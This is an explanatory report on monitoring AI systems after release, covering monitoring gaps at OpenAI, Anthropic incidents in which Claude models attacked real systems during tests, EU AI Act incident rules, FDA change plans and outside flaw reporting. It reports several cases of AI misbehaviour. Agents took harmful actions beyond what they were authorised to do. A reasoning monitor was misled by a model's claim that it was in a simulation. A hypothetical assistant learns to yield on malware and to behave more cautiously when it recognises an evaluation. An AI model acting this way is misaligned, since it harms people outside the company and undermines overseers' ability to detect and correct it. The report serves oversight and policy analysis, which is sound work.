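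Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Even a perfect monitor would have missed violations in the rest. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses the nonprofits found in its production safeguards, but they have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

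Anthropic's pauses came after Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Before resuming its own tests, it added a classifier that can block a suspicious action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. By 31 August, the security tests and most training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments remained paused.

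Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents to test newer models. In one simulated security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these figures may not predict their behavior on real systems.

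The company also tested its monitors on the three incidents it had analysed in depth. It says the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers used in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would also have caught two, but missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true.

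Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safeguards on 16 November, citing at least 80 security incidents and seeking changes to how the company tests models. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. It has started a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and other outside evaluators access to internal systems.

### When to stop and when to repair in use

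OpenAI says it will slow or stop development or deployment when it finds an unacceptable safety risk that it cannot sufficiently control. To apply such a commitment, a company has to decide how much harm it would accept while engineers work on a repair. A rough estimate is

expected serious actions = tasks per day × share with a serious action × days of repair × share that safeguards fail to block

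Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a day, one task in 10,000 includes a serious unauthorised action, and the repair takes 14 days. Without a safeguard, the company should expect 1.4 such actions before the repair is ready. A safeguard that blocks 90% of them would reduce this to 0.14. That might be acceptable if the action were posting an unfinished document to the wrong internal channel, but not if it were deleting a hospital's records.

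A company often does not know these rates after a new kind of failure. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the long-running model's behaviour, so they could not show how often it would happen again or whether the safeguards would stop it. Pausing was the safer choice because the next failure could have affected people outside the company before anyone intervened.

The case for keeping Atlas available was stronger because OpenAI found the attacks in its own tests and could train a new version before it saw criminals use them. But it did not publish how often the attacks worked or how well confirmation requests would have limited the damage, so outsiders cannot judge whether keeping Atlas available was the right decision. If criminals had already been using the attacks to hijack users' accounts, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to switch off agent mode until the fix was ready.

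Engineers can stop one of an agent's activities without withdrawing the whole product. If its emails are the problem, they can remove its ability to send them and let it continue to write drafts. This works only if the restriction is enforced outside the model, because an agent that has already ignored instructions might also ignore an instruction not to send emails.

If the monitoring itself fails, the company has reason to make the pause wider, because it can no longer tell how many other tasks are affected. Staff also need authority to stop the agent before they understand the cause. In September, OpenAI's monitor and reviewer both detected the problem, but the model kept running while people were unsure what to do.

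The developer should set the conditions for restarting an agent before commercial pressure builds. Engineers can replay the incident many times with small changes, check that safeguards block the harmful action before it takes effect, and measure false alarms on similar harmless tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show that the failure rate on such a test is below one in 1,000. They should do these runs in a simulator. They can then release the agent in stages with limited permissions, and revoke those permissions if the failure returns.

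## Rules that require monitoring after release

The companies described so far mostly chose for themselves what to measure, whom to tell about a failure and when to stop. Two bodies of law now limit that choice. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor certain AI systems for as long as they are in use and to report serious incidents. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise planned updates to a device in advance, provided each update passes agreed tests.

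### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The Act's monitoring duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include AI used in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the courts and access to essential services. They also include AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI affects its safety. ChatGPT, Meta's characters and NVIDIA's assistant would probably not be high-risk in ordinary use. The pharmacy's chatbot could be high-risk if its dosing advice made it a medical device.

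The company that puts a system on the market under its own name is the "provider", even if it rents the underlying model. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a "deployer".

*Article 72*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires every provider to have a monitoring system based on a written plan, which is part of the AI system's technical documentation. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how it interacts with other AI systems.

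The word "actively" in Article 72 suggests that waiting for complaints is not enough, because users who give no feedback, like most of NVIDIA's, may also have received bad answers. But the article sets no sample size, maximum failure rate or interval between reviews. It requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so two providers of similar systems could do very different amounts of testing and both comply.

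The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers could fit the monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission had not yet issued the template when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026. The text published by EUR-Lex gives it until 2 September 2027. If the Commission takes until then, the first providers will have three months to adapt their plans.

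### Serious incidents and the duties of users

The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider learns of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

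The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This matters for fast repairs such as OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update. A provider of a high-risk system could still act that quickly, but it should first notify the authorities of the change and save the faulty version with its instructions and logs.

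The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that normal use presents a risk, they must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that "immediately" means within 24 hours in draft guidance. If a deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duty.

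The European Commission published its draft guidance on serious AI incidents in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The AI Act required the guidance by August 2025, and the Commission had still not published the final version a year after that deadline.

Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, as in banking or medical devices, the AI Act requires a provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it means no single authority will receive every report about AI.

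### When the duties begin

The Omnibus delayed the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay applies to the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most duties, including those of deployers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the later dates.

The articles on monitoring plans and incident reports are in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not change that chapter's start date. Read literally, these articles have applied since 2 August 2026. They probably have little practical effect yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check do not apply until the later dates. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, since the Omnibus does not address the point.

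The Act applies to systems in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore have a reason not to update an old system, even if the update would make it safer.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect many people across the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against theft. It must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission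 does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

These duties have applied since August 2025. The voluntary Code of Practice, published a month earlier, gives companies a detailed way to meet them. Its signatories agree to monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback and rewards for people who find faults. They must give qualified outside evaluators access to their models and send the AI Office an updated report on the most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta declined, but Article 55 still binds it if it provides a model with systemic risk.

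The Code's reporting deadlines largely match those for high-risk systems, but it adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so under this rule an initial report would have been due by 25 July.

Whether the rule applied is disputed, because the agents were running in a test and not in a released product. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

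### What the EU has enforced

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

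In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received safety questions. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents they had had and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the companies had sent incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

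A duty to report incidents depends on the company's own monitoring. METR and Redwood Research estimated that up to a quarter of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was not eligible for monitoring, and the company cannot report an incident in that traffic unless somebody else notices it.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that inadequate safeguards can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of Virkkunen's remarks in November, the only publicly known steps on safety were requests for information, which do not establish that either company broke the law.

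### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

The maker of a US medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If the maker retrains the device's software often, each version could need a new application. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can then release the changes described in the plan without a new application.

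The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. They have to stay within the device's intended use.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
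- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA gave an example in a 2019 discussion paper, before the present rules existed. Software in an intensive care unit analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The planned modification is to retrain the software on data from real use to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The protocol covers how the maker will gather and label new data, compare the versions and analyse the results. An impact assessment would have to consider the risk that software retrained to sound fewer false alarms also misses an unstable patient.

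If the retrained software passes, the maker can release it without another review. In a second version of the example, the maker finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this. The plan did not include prediction, so the maker needs a new review, no matter how accurate the predictions are.

The details of the protocol can decide whether a version passes. In an invented example, the protocol requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of emergencies detected to stay above 93%. A version that detects 950 of 1,000 emergencies passes because its interval starts at about 93.6%, but one that detects 190 of 200, which is also 95%, fails because the smaller sample lowers the start of its interval to about 92%. A maker that could choose the pass mark or the sample after seeing the results could make almost any version pass.

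### How well makers and regulators monitor approved devices

A change plan can include monitoring in real use. US makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, but studies suggest this reporting system provides little information about AI devices.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse event reports for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the system is insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. The system relies on someone noticing a particular event and connecting it with the device. A gradual loss of accuracy, such as one caused by a change in a hospital's patients, may produce no such event.

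*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) looked at the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Only 9% of the summaries described a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. Other makers may have monitored their devices without mentioning it in the summary, so the share of devices actually monitored may be higher.

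Recalls provide some evidence about actual failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls could mean that makers detect faults quickly or that devices reach patients with faults that better testing would have found. The low overall number is also hard to interpret, because a device that nobody monitors will have few recalls too.

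### A chatbot that changes every month

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to keep looking for problems after release, while a change plan under the US rules determines which new versions a maker may release. The two overlap somewhat, because the AI Act also covers planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but under Article 43, a system that continues to learn does not need one for changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment.

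Neither set of rules would place many requirements on monthly updates to an ordinary chatbot. The FDA's device rules would apply only if the maker intended the chatbot for medical use, and Article 72 would apply only if it was high-risk. If the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer would still have duties under Article 55.

Suppose instead that the product is a medical chatbot that both regulators cover. In the EU, the provider would have to monitor every version and decide whether each monthly update was a substantial modification. In the US, the maker could release a monthly update under its plan if the plan described that kind of change and the new version passed its tests. Retraining the chatbot to recognise more drug names would fit such a plan. Replacing the whole model with a supplier's latest version would be much harder to fit, because the maker could not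 say in advance what would change.

Frequent updates also give poor versions more chances to pass by luck. If each inferior version has a 5% chance of passing the test, and the maker tests one every month, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass within a year. Monthly updates therefore need stricter pass marks than a single update, and fresh test cases for each version.

Advance authorisation also covers only the failures that somebody thought to test for. A change plan built from OpenAI's formal evaluations of April 2025 would have allowed the flattering GPT-4o update, which monitoring caught only after it reached users. A regulator that wants to prevent known failures and limit unforeseen ones has to require tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

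### Systems that learn while people use them

All the loops described so far produce separate model versions. Even Meta, which retrained its social chatbots every few weeks, could freeze and test a candidate before releasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a system whose weights change as it talks to users. Within a few months, the results of a pre-release test would no longer describe the model in use. An engineer can delete a harmful note that a chatbot has stored about a user, but has no reliable way to remove a harmful habit from the weights.

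The essay's example is a hypothetical coding assistant that at first refuses to help with malware. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from users' satisfaction, it gradually learns to give in to objections, even if no one attacks it. It might also learn to recognise evaluations by their style and behave more cautiously during them. More frequent testing would not fully solve this, because the assistant could learn from the tests.

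One proposed response is a "drift bound", which requires a new evaluation once the system has moved more than a set distance from the version that evaluators tested. Whether a company notices gradual change depends on which version it uses for comparison. Suppose a system starts with one dangerous answer per 1,000, and learning raises the rate by 5% a week. A weekly test of 3,000 answers would find an average of 3 dangerous answers in the first week and 3.15 in the second, a difference too small to detect. After 26 weeks the rate would be about 3.6 per 1,000. A comparison with the original version would show this change, but a company that compared each version only with the previous week's would probably never raise an alarm.

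The essay also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the system has learned, separating the parts that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn, and giving regulators continuous access. Researchers could also check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but they do not yet have tools that do this reliably for a changing model. In January 2026, the Oxford essay judged that this kind of learning had not arrived at scale for the most capable models and was still some way off.

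Existing rules can accommodate AI systems that keep learning after release, if they learn slowly enough to be tested. The FDA's guidance allows plans with automatic updates, and the EU exemption for planned changes was written for systems that keep learning. Both require the developer to say beforehand what may change. A system could collect lessons during the day, test them on a copy at night and adopt them only if the copy passes. A system that changes after each conversation would leave no time for a test, so neither a list of planned changes nor a monthly report would give much assurance about its next answer.

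### Reports from outside testers

Monitoring laws mostly rely on companies to find failures in their own systems. In his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, based on a 2025 paper he co-wrote, Longpre argues that companies also need reports from outsiders. General-purpose AI systems reach about a billion people in dozens of languages, and no internal team is fluent in all those languages or has enough doctors, lawyers and other specialists. Outside researchers can already test models with public chat data, but they often have no good way to report what they find. Longpre says that people who discover a flaw usually keep it to themselves, email a single company or post it on social media.

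The proposal has three parts. The first is a standard report form with the details a company needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Because a model's answers vary, a useful report would include the model version, the exact prompts and how many attempts failed. The second is a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow published rules. The third is a shared system that sends each report to everyone who can act on it. A report of a jailbreak that works on models from four developers would go to all four, and companies that build products on those models might need it too.

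Software security has had such arrangements for years. Google alone paid outside researchers $12 million in one year for reporting security flaws. The protections rarely extend to other failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice.

AI companies have adopted parts of the idea. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that makes a model answer a whole set of questions about dangerous weapons. These programmes reward one narrow type of flaw, so a nurse who finds that a chatbot misreads doses in Hausa would not qualify. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice go further on legal protection by promising not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models or publish findings, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not deliberately accessing users' private data. A shared system for distributing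 reports is the least developed part, and Longpre said his group still had to build it.

The main objection is the staff time needed to read the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used program curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of the security reports his project received that year had described real vulnerabilities. About 20% looked like worthless text written by AI. The project stopped paying rewards in January 2026. If each report takes half an hour to check and 5% are real, staff spend ten hours for every real flaw they find. A large AI company can spare this time more easily than a small one. Chatbots also have far more users who might report a disappointing answer.

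A standard form would let software rerun the prompts and set aside reports it cannot reproduce. But some serious failures are rare, and a failure that occurs once in 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in ten reruns. Staff would therefore still need to read any set-aside reports that describe severe harm.

Duplicates are easier to handle, because software can group reports of the same flaw. The number of reports doesn't measure how often a model fails, since a jailbreak that spreads on social media may produce hundreds of reports in a day while a wrong dose in a model's answer produces none. Companies also worry that attackers will claim to be researchers. A conditional safe harbour reduces this danger, because it protects only people who report a flaw privately and take no more data than they need to demonstrate it. The company can still act against anyone else.
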